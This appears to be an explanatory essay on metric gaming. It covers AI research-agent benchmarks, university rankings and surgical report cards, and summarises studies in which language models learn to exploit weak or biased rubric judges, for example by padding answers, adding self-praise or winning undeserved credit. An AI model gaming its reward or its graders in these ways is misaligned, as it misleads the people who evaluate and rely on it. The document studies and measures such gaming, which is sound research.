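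Northeastern's residence halls and faculty hiring support this reply, as would any real reduction in pressure sores or restraints at nursing homes, because the institution had to do something for students or residents to earn the higher score. Tracking law graduates partly supports it, since applicants gain information but current students lose some of the career staff's time. The brochures don't support it at all, and the scholarships barely do, because one school's gain in test scores was mostly another's loss.

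An item's importance doesn't determine how much more of it is needed. A law school has good reason to want able students, but that doesn't settle whether the next scholarship should go to someone with a slightly higher score or someone who can't afford to attend. Weights that seem sensible as a description of a good school can be a poor guide to how that school should spend additional money.

In the first tests of DeepResearch Bench II, every agent missed more than half of the facts the criteria asked for. Work on finding those facts probably improved the reports. But an agent that already finds nearly all of them may help the reader more by explaining which ones matter, even if the rubric gives more credit for finding another.

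### What research rubrics score

ResearchRubrics sorts its criteria into six categories: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. Explicit and implicit requirements make up most of the criteria. Implicit requirements are things a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Sharma and colleagues found that implicit requirements and synthesis accounted for 45–50% of the agents' failures. A developer trying to raise an agent's score would therefore have reason to improve both, which would probably be good for readers.

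An average task in DeepResearch Bench II has 52.9 criteria for recalling information, 12.8 for analysis and 5.7 for presentation. Since every criterion counts equally, recall carries about 74% of the weight, analysis 18% and presentation 8%. A developer who raises the recall pass rate by ten percentage points adds about 7.4 points to the total score, while the same improvement in analysis adds only 1.8.

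These proportions seem to result from how Li and colleagues built the rubrics. They told the model writing the criteria to split them as finely as possible and to produce between 50 and 200 per task, and facts are easier to split than arguments. In one example from the instructions, about the museum theorist Peter van Mensch, 38 of the 89 criteria each cover a single publication. A report could earn more points by listing his publications than by meeting all 19 criteria for analysis.

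Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, took a different approach. They drew on 80 existing standards for research and professional reports to define seven dimensions of quality, which count equally toward the overall score:

- whether the report fulfils the request
- sound analysis
- coherent structure
- format and style
- ethics
- enough evidence
- accurate and reliable evidence

A judge model scores the first five by applying the same 101 items to every report. Of these, 66 measure whether the report covers something and 35 measure how well it does so. A separate program scores the last two by checking claims against the report's sources.

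The dimension for sufficient evidence includes the number of claims, citations and references. Han and colleagues found that research agents scored poorly on the number of references. A developer could raise that number by making the agent read more widely, or just by making it add unnecessary citations.

Han and colleagues' results also suggest that improving a report's evidence can make the report worse in other ways. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 web search in a reasoning mode, its score for accurate and reliable evidence rose from 2.27 to 6.92 on a ten-point scale, and its score for having enough evidence rose from 4.22 to 7.62. Its overall score rose from 5.67 to 6.41, but its average on the other five dimensions fell from 6.64 to 6.07, with declines in all five. They suggest that bringing in varied outside material can make the question and the argument less clear. Most readers would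 probably accept a slightly less coherent report in exchange for much better evidence. The comparison shows that these qualities can conflict, but it doesn't show that optimization causes the conflict, because nobody trained the model on DEER for it.

The scores partly reflect expert opinion. On 45 reports, judge models using the full DEER method had an average correlation of 0.73 with human experts, compared with 0.81 between experts. That supports the claim that Han and colleagues chose items that matter. But developers had not optimized those reports against DEER, and by Goodhart's law the correlation may weaken once they do.

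Some newer benchmarks concentrate even more on coverage. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, use 44,102 criteria for 144 cases, an average of about 306 per case. They score breadth across research directions and depth along chains of related knowledge, then take the geometric mean:

$$\text{coverage} = \sqrt{\text{breadth} \times \text{depth}}$$

The score is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, so an agent with 80% breadth and 20% depth scores 40%, while one with 50% on each scores 50%. An ordinary average would give both 50%. The formula therefore discourages agents from sacrificing depth for breadth, but not from sacrificing qualities that neither number measures. The best of the 16 agents tested scored 57%.

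*RubricAtlas* (2026) scores how completely a report carries out the analyses that experts usually include. It leaves the validity of the arguments out of the combined score because the rules it tested for judging validity need more work. This precaution is sensible when the score is used to measure reports, but an agent trained on it would earn points for including an analysis and nothing extra for getting the reasoning right. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar incentive for a teacher whose bonus covers only the skills the employer can measure.

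### What gets little or no weight

The published categories show which qualities each benchmark covers, but the individual criteria in ResearchRubrics vary by task and may reward qualities not listed in its categories.

| Quality | ResearchRubrics | DeepResearch Bench II | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reading time | Some credit for concision and some penalties for verbosity | No deduction for length | Readability and concise writing, but no measure of time |
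| Calibrated uncertainty | No category | No category | Credit for stating assumptions and limits, but no check of confidence against results |
| Independent sources | Relevance and support for claims | Mainly whether the report states the right facts | Credit for using varied sources, but no category for whether they share an origin |
| Fit to the reader's knowledge | Part of communication quality | Largely missing, as Li and colleagues acknowledge | Explanations and examples that help readers follow |
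| No false claims beyond the listed points | Only where a penalty applies | No deduction | Checks claims throughout the report against its sources |

Agents' reports can take a long time to read. Sharma and colleagues put their length at 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words per minute, reading one would take from a quarter of an hour to more than two and a half hours. On DeepResearch Bench II, a 100-word paragraph that meets one more criterion adds about 1.4 points on an average task. Twenty such paragraphs would add 28 points and more than eight minutes of reading time, which is not factored into the score.

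Longer reports scored higher on ResearchRubrics. The correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents, so length on its own could account for only 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. Sharma and colleagues think the link mostly reflects useful information, but they note that separating the two would require an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed. Even useful information can be too much for a reader who wants to make a quick decision.

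DeepResearch Bench II gives agents a reason to hide their doubts. One of its criteria requires a report to state explicitly that van Mensch retired in 2011. Suppose an agent has found that date on one unreliable page. Stating the date flatly earns the point if it is right and loses nothing if it is wrong. Writing that he may have retired in 2011 can't score any higher, and it might not earn the point, because the judge could decide that the report hasn't clearly met the criterion.

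DEER's fact-checking increases the penalty for unsupported claims. It also rewards stating assumptions and limits, which gives agents some reason to be open about what they don't know. Neither feature tests calibration, so a report could list its limitations at the start and then state every finding with the same confidence.

Sources can be varied without being independent. Suppose a battery company announces a 40% gain in efficiency and ten news sites rewrite the press release. A report could cite all ten articles, and each would support the claim, but the evidence would still come from a single interested party. DEER's measure of source diversity discourages heavy reliance on a few documents, which helps in many cases but wouldn't necessarily catch this one. Li and colleagues include cross-checking and source credibility in their description of recall, but their example criteria mostly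 test whether the report states a particular fact. An agent could take longer to find the one laboratory that repeated the company's test than to collect the ten articles, and it might earn no more points under these rubrics.

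## Exploiting the judge and exploiting gaps in the rubric

A report can score too high because the judge credits a criterion that the report hasn't met, or because no criterion covers what is wrong with the report. In the heat-pump example, a judge might mistakenly give a report the 5 points for comparing running costs when it says only that they vary. Another report might compare the costs properly but recommend a pump too small for the house. The rubric has no criterion about size, so even a judge that scored every criterion correctly would deduct nothing.

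*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a simpler gap. If a rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital, an answer that also makes a false statement still gets full marks. A better judge would prevent credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, but it wouldn't fix a missing criterion.

### Reputation surveys and Clemson

The judges in the U.S. News reputation survey often know little about the universities they rate, and they have a stake in the result. They rate the undergraduate programmes of hundreds of universities from 1 ("marginal") to 5 ("distinguished"). In 2009 their answers counted for 25% of a university's score.

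In June of that year Catherine Watt, who had run Clemson University's institutional research office, told a conference how Clemson had climbed from 38th to 22nd among public research universities. According to the news site Inside Higher Ed, she said that Clemson officials filling in the survey rated "all programs other than Clemson below average", and that other presidents surely did the same. *Clemson official* (Pope, 2009) reported that Watt later said accounts of the talk had missed its point.

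Clemson denied the claim and released some of the forms, which partly support the claim. The president, James Barker, rated Clemson "strong", or 4 out of 5, and rated no other national university that high, including Harvard, Stanford and Yale. Of the other 259 universities, 18 got a 3, 94 got a 2, 126 got a 1 and 21 got a "don't know". The provost, however, rated 29 universities as high as Clemson or higher. Barker told Inside Higher Ed that he was a hard grader who was judging the undergraduate experience, and that one form among hundreds couldn't change a ranking.

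Barker's arithmetic is correct. If 300 officials rate a university, one official giving it a 2 instead of a 4 lowers its average by less than 0.01, and 15 would have to do so to lower it by 0.1. U.S. News also drops some of the highest and lowest scores. The Washington Examiner's *Clemson president gives low grade to other schools* quotes the head of rankings at U.S. News, who was confident that such voting had no meaningful statistical effect. If every official marked down every rival equally, all the averages would fall and the order would barely change.

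Low marks for rivals therefore probably explain little of Clemson's climb. Watt described many other changes. Clemson trimmed classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19 while letting a class of 55 grow to 70. It began including benefits in its reported faculty pay, as the magazine's rules required. Its graduation rate rose from 72% to 78%. That looks like improvement, although Clemson had also become more selective.

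Careless ratings may be a bigger problem than dishonest ones. Inside Higher Ed asked 48 other public universities for their forms and found little gaming as blatant as Clemson's among the 18 that supplied them, although at 15 of those the president or provost rated their own university "distinguished". At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a vice provost filled in the form on the provost's behalf and rated 260 universities "adequate", including Harvard and MIT. He considered this a neutral answer to an impossible question. The University of Vermont's president spent 10 to 15 seconds on each university.

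Officials have increasingly ignored the survey. Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, reports that the response rate fell from 68% in 1989 to 48% in 2009 and 30.8% in 2023, and attributes the decline to the survey's history of dubious and self-serving ratings. The survey still kept its 20% weight in the 2026 rankings, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking*.

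### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

A model in training may receive a million scores from the same judge. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, training can reinforce whatever triggers it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's newly earned credit came from such mistakes. They work at Scale AI, the company behind ResearchRubrics.

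They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The model answered in at most 2,000 tokens, without searching for sources. Other language models had written a rubric for each question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge credited. The model made five passes through the data, attempting each question 16 times per pass.

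For each subject, one training run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference and played no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

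Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 questions it hadn't trained on. They looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in A \cap R} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A} w_c}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't at the previous test, $R$ is the set that all three panel models reject, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is conservative because a criterion that only two of the three models reject doesn't count as exploited.

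| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Even before training, roughly a third of the credits that the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave on medical criteria were undeserved. These undeserved credits made up only 10.3% of its verdicts, but the untrained model met only about a quarter of the criteria, so it received few credits overall.

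The rate covers only new credits, so its later rise could mean that the model got better at winning undeserved credit or that it ran out of criteria it could learn to meet properly. Either way, the training score became misleading. With the weak judge, it kept rising while the panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model therefore kept most of its early improvement by the panel's standard.

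The results were much the same on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, got higher panel scores in medicine, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a way of varying the rewarded criteria, also found a model learning to satisfy its training judge without writing better answers.

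### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. One criterion in their data requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers below show how a judge could wrongly credit this criterion by making each type of mistake.

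| Mistake | Share of cases | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." (no mention of dilution) |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | "Pregnant women can seem anaemic even though they are making more red cells." |
| Accepting a statement that is only loosely related | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes during pregnancy." |

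The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training, so the mistakes are probably not peculiar to GPT-4o-mini. In about a third of all cases, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when only one was present. Splitting such criteria in two might prevent some of these errors. Clearer instructions may help keep the judge from giving credit for loosely related statements. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, tells its judge not to reward a report for merely mentioning related topics.

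### A signal for when to stop training

Running a panel of three expensive models throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each test, the model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

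$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the model gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is $\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.5$, or about −0.22. A gap of zero would mean that the rubric doesn't change how likely the model is to write those answers.

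This works because the model already does much better when it can see the rubric. The panel scored the untrained medical model 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. The gap shrinks as training teaches the model to write similar answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end, so under the weak judge it gave no signal to stop early.

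The benefit was modest. In the medical run with the weak judge, the signal pointed to step 250, and using that checkpoint would have avoided the later 0.02-point drop in the panel's score. The signal also can't reveal a gap in the rubric, because it measures how close the model has come to the answers it writes when told to follow that rubric. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until near the end of training, even though those models' answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

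### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

For their second experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them. Without it, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

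| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This is a clear case of gaming under the working test if the judges without a rubric count as an independent measure. They were the same models as the judges with a rubric, so they could share blind spots. Their instructions also favoured the untrained model's style, because they had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable view of medical advice, but someone who mainly wanted thorough coverage might have been less harsh on the long list. No doctors compared the two sets of answers.

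A weak training judge made the decline worse. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, the medical model's overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. The science model's fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge made the decline more than half smaller in medicine and about four-fifths smaller in science, but even the science model trained with it won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

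The effect was smaller on HealthBench questions. The trained medical model's overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 407 of the 718 questions where both kinds of judging produced a winner. The smaller drop in ratings is more likely due to the different questions than to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest may be part of the reason. The model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges giving these ratings didn't see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop.

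### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

To find out why the rubric missed the decline, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 of its criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, those that check whether something is absent carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. Even though rubric writers can list the facts a good answer needs, they can't list every way an answer might mislead.

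After training, the answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The judges without a rubric nevertheless rated the trained model's answers slightly less safe.

The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how many more, but their correlations suggest that the answers contained more false claims because they made more claims overall. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were false barely changed (−0.01). If 10% of claims are false, going from 20 claims to 50 raises the number of errors from two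 to five. The panel's scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, so a longer answer could lose marks even if its share of false claims stayed the same.

The longer answer still gives readers more false statements to act on. But much of the harm may come from its length rather than from the model becoming less accurate about individual facts.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the experiment with the same base model and medical questions but a different training judge, and found a larger effect. The average answer grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195. Judged without a rubric, the trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained one. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. The damage was milder on their science questions, where the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons.

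Ryu and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises because absence criteria carry too little weight. Giving these criteria more weight raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and the answers stayed just as long. Adding two general criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct, raised the win rate from 3.1% to only 4.3%.

These results suggest that the weights alone don't cause the problem. One likely reason for the first result is that the existing absence criteria cover only particular faults, so giving them more weight does nothing about others. The two general criteria do cover those other faults, but each is scored pass or fail for the whole answer. An answer with one unnecessary sentence fails just as an answer with thirty does, so cutting 29 of the thirty doesn't raise the reward. A reward based on scoring each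 sentence separately did much better, winning 68% of comparisons.

Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for judging without a rubric as Mahmoud and colleagues, so their result doesn't settle whether those instructions were too harsh on long answers. They also tried other instructions, but not on the models trained on rubric coverage alone.

Both experiments used small models that answered from memory. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. They tested the larger models only in medicine and only with the weak judge. The link they found between presence criteria and worse answers is correlational. They counted a credit as "undeserved" if the panel rejected it. They also compared the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers. On a measure of agreement, the panel models scored about 80 out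 of 100 and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored about 75. The panel is therefore better than the weak judge, but by less than the word "reference" might suggest.

### Planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted one bias at a time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, on the sum of two scores. One judge marked the answer against its rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a particular feature. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the bonus began to drive the total.

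They tried four features: certain words, a tone with blessings and friendly closings, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. They tested each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings.

| Planted bias | HealthBench | VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | step 68 | not exploited |
| Certain words | step 91 | step 116 |
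| Three-part format | not exploited | step 301 |
| Self-praise | step 460 | step 478 |

These are the steps at which the bonus had clearly begun to raise the score and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. The exact step depends on the researchers' thresholds. For the three-part format, it ranges from step 301 to step 443 across reasonable thresholds. A bias that the model did not exploit in these runs might still have affected a longer one.

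Models learned to exploit a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature it rewarded. Wang and colleagues measured this in the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones. A ratio of 1 means no association. On VerInstruct it was 1.09 for the favoured words and 0.53 for self-praise, which the model took four times as long to exploit. Their explanation is that training on the task also reinforces features that accompany success. The pattern held within each dataset, but each had only three exploited biases, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

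Once a model had found a bias, the favored feature spread faster if the model could produce it easily. In five settings, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Stronger models might find such formats easier to produce and exploit a bias toward them sooner.

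Exploiting a bias also made the model perform worse. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised this score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On a separate test of following instructions, all three exploited biases from VerInstruct also left the model below its starting score.

A human reading the training logs could easily spot self-praise in the answers. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to do this without access to the two separate scores. On average, it located the start of the exploitation to within 20 steps, while simpler monitors that looked at isolated samples missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained an exploited bias, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Most real biases, such as a preference for confident prose, are also more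 complex than a flat bonus for an arbitrary feature and may be harder to notice.

### From short answers to research reports

Research reports are longer than these answers and depend on sources the judge may not know, so judging them is probably harder. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 160 pairs of reports of similar length. In each pair, one report had scored moderately higher on its benchmark's rubric, and people had removed pairs where they completely disagreed with that result. Without the rubric, general-purpose language models picked the higher-scoring report 75% to 92% of the time. Smaller models built to score answers did worse, with none above 69%. Common problems included judging the wrong qualities and not knowing recent facts.

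Judges with and without a rubric mostly agreed about reports from models that had not been trained on those rubrics. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical model, the two kinds of judge agreed on only 27.8% of the questions where both picked a winner. Goodhart's law predicts such a drop, but part of the difference must come from the tasks and the way Liu and colleagues chose their pairs.

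Rubrics for research tasks can also reward the wrong conclusion. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a question asked for the exact probability that a drug prevents an illness, but the supplied evidence included no prevention trials. A model-written rubric awarded points for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. The judge applied the rubric correctly, giving 100 to an answer that claimed 0.0% and 36 to an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such number.

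Across 150 questions that deliberately ask for more than the evidence supports, another model could exploit 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. The rates may be lower for ordinary research tasks. They also depended heavily on how the researchers checked for violations. On a harder set of questions, changing the checker while keeping the same rubrics, answers and scores moved the rate from 33% to 76%.

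Plain padding seems less dangerous. *RubricAtlas* lengthened 30 research reports by 40% with irrelevant text and found no detectable rise in their scores, although the test was too small to rule out gains of up to about three points. Much of the medical models' extra text, by contrast, met rubric criteria. A research agent has even more material to add, since each search can turn up another relevant fact.

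Some developers also reward length directly. *Dr.Credit* (2026), another method for training research agents, bases 70% of its reward on the rubric and 5% on the length of the report, up to a cap. An agent trained this way would have a reason to write more even if the extra text met no further criteria.

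## Choosing which cases are counted

Selection means changing which cases enter the score. A surgeon who declines to operate on a frail patient keeps that patient out of the surgical death rate. In relabelling, the surgeon operates on the same patient but records the case in a way that scores better, for example by noting a lung disease that makes a death look less surprising.

Risk adjustment removes the reward for turning away sick patients only if the statistical model knows as much as the surgeon. Suppose 1,000 patients need heart surgery at one hospital:

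| Patients | Number | Risk of death the model predicts | Risk the surgeon can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier | 900 | 1% | 1% |
| Sick | 50 | 10% | 4% |
| Sick and frail | 50 | 10% | 16% |

If the hospital operates on everyone, 19 patients die, as many as the model predicts. If it turns away the frail patients, 11 die against a prediction of 14. With a statewide death rate of 1.9%, the hospital's adjusted rate falls from 1.9% to 1.5%. But suppose the frail patients get drugs instead and 20% of them die. That is 10 deaths, two more than with surgery, even though the hospital's published rate has improved.

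### Bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

New York published adjusted death rates for each hospital's bypass operations in December 1990. Zhang (2011) recounts in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* that the state hadn't planned to release figures for individual surgeons, but the newspaper Newsday sued for them and printed them a year later. Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

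Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that surgeons might avoid sick patients even if the model predicted patients' risk correctly on average. Weak surgeons get nearly the same results as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide the difference by operating mostly on them. A few unlucky deaths can also hurt a surgeon's reputation more than a few lucky survivals help it. In one survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

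Dranove and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They took the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began and subtracted the change in other states over the same period. This removes national trends, such as the spread of bypass surgery to healthier patients, provided the two states would have changed as much as the others without report cards.

Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for two groups of elderly patients: everyone who had bypass surgery and everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could affect who was in the first group but not the second. The researchers measured how ill patients already were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before the surgery or heart attack.

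| Average hospital costs in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Heart attack patients' earlier costs rose at about the same rate everywhere, but the group of patients receiving bypass surgery in the two report-card states became healthier. After controlling for differences between hospitals, states and years, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the report cards reduced the average severity of illness among bypass patients by 3.7% to 5.3%.

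Among the heart attack patients, who might have needed surgery, the chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. All the extra operations went to healthier patients, whose readmissions for heart failure fell slightly, by about 0.2 points. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital the year before, did not have more bypasses, and they had fewer angioplasties, an alternative treatment that opens the artery from inside. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two points, compared with a rate of 9.4% among all heart attack patients in 1994. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points assuming the reports took effect in both states in 1993, but there was no detectable rise assuming New York's took effect in 1991.

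Hospital spending on the average heart attack patient rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run, because the health system spent more while sicker patients did worse.

This meets the working test for gaming fairly well, because the death rate after surgery improved while results for the wider group of patients got worse. But only two states adopted these report cards, so another change there at the same time could account for some of the effect. The rise in heart failure among sicker patients still appeared when the two states were compared only with their neighbours, and when earlier trends were corrected for. The rise in spending was smaller in the comparison with neighbouring states and no longer statistically significant. Previous hospital costs are also a crude measure of illness, since about 70% of heart attack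 patients had none. The data cover at most the first four years, before weak surgeons had much time to improve or leave the field.

### Falling death rates and better matching

Supporters of the New York programme could point to a large fall in deaths after bypass surgery. An earlier study cited by Dranove and colleagues estimated that the report cards had cut deaths within 30 days by 0.7 percentage points. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had surgery, they found a similar fall of about one percentage point in deaths within a year. They attribute it to healthier patients having surgery. Counting only surgical patients would also show an improvement in the invented hospital.

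Critics suspected that some of the fall in New York's adjusted death rate came from changes in record-keeping. Hospital staff recorded more risk factors, such as lung disease, once the state used them to calculate expected deaths. If a hospital has 12 deaths and better-documented illness raises the expected number from 12 to 15, its adjusted rate falls by a fifth without any change in care. Staff might have exaggerated, or they might have started recording conditions they used to leave out. The number of recorded risk factors would rise either way, so it can't settle the dispute. This problem matters less for the findings of Dranove and colleagues, who measured illness from earlier hospital bills instead of the risk factors staff recorded before surgery.

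The report cards also seem to have led sicker patients to better hospitals. After they were introduced, heart attack patients within each hospital had more similar medical histories, as one would expect if sicker and healthier patients were going to different hospitals. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were much healthier. Teaching status is only a rough measure of quality, but if teaching hospitals were better at difficult operations, the change helped the patients who reached them.

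Some hospitals made improvements that were clearly not gaming. Zhang describes a hospital where the most skilled surgeon was so busy with planned operations that two surgeons without good training in adult heart surgery handled most of the urgent cases. The hospital hired another surgeon to free up its best one, and asked the two who had been handling urgent cases to stop doing bypasses.

### Whether surgeons or patients did the selecting

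The average severity of illness among bypass patients can fall without surgeons turning anyone away. The death rates might frighten sicker patients into choosing drugs, or reassure healthier ones enough to choose surgery. Cardiologists might also send their sickest patients to another state. Moving patients between hospitals in the same state could improve one hospital's figures, but it couldn't by itself lower the state average.

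In *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients*, Chen and Meinecke (2012) studied Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, when hospitals and surgeons already had a reason to select patients but the public couldn't yet see the reports. Any selection in that period must have come from providers, whereas providers and patients could both select once the reports became public. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, the study found no selection by providers, and the death rate fell by only 0.05 percentage points. This weakens the claim that surgeons selected patients because of the reports, but surgeons may have had less to fear from reports that patients hadn't seen.

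Reports on individual surgeons can also set a surgeon's interests against the hospital's. A hospital lowers its death rate by giving the riskiest patients to its best surgeon, but this puts the surgeon's own score at risk. Zhang found that hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn matched patients this way more often after New York published hospital figures, and that the effect weakened after the surgeons' figures came out. There was no overall effect across the state. Zhang suggests that stronger competition explains the difference.

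In Pennsylvania, Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found that the reports reduced the number of patients who went to surgeons with poor ratings or none, but had no effect on the number who went to better-rated surgeons. Patients at every level of illness became less likely to have surgery from a low-rated surgeon, which was a benefit if the ratings were accurate.

More recent reviews have not settled the question. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that earlier reviews found mostly positive effects on patients' outcomes, though the studies varied widely. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) found modest improvements in some outcomes, but also signs that surgeons avoided high-risk cases. Neither conclusion rules out the harm that Dranove and colleagues measured, because a programme can improve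 care for the patients who get surgery and still leave others without it.

Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. A hospital that refused to operate on a heart attack patient would then still have to count the death if the patient died.

### Students outside the formula

Law schools could keep low-scoring students out of their median LSAT score without rejecting them. U.S. News long counted only full-time entrants when it calculated the median, and Espeland and Sauder found that some schools responded by steering applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. In the earlier example of a class with scores of 155, 157, 160, 163 and 168, moving the two lowest scorers to the part-time programme raises the median from 160 to 163, even though the school still teaches the same five people.

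U.S. News later began to count part-time students. Schools could still admit fewer first-year students and replace them a year later with transfers, whose test scores didn't enter the median. This route requires students to change schools, though a year of law-school grades may be better evidence about an applicant than a test score. But a school that wanted better evidence would have had the same reason to use this route before the rankings.

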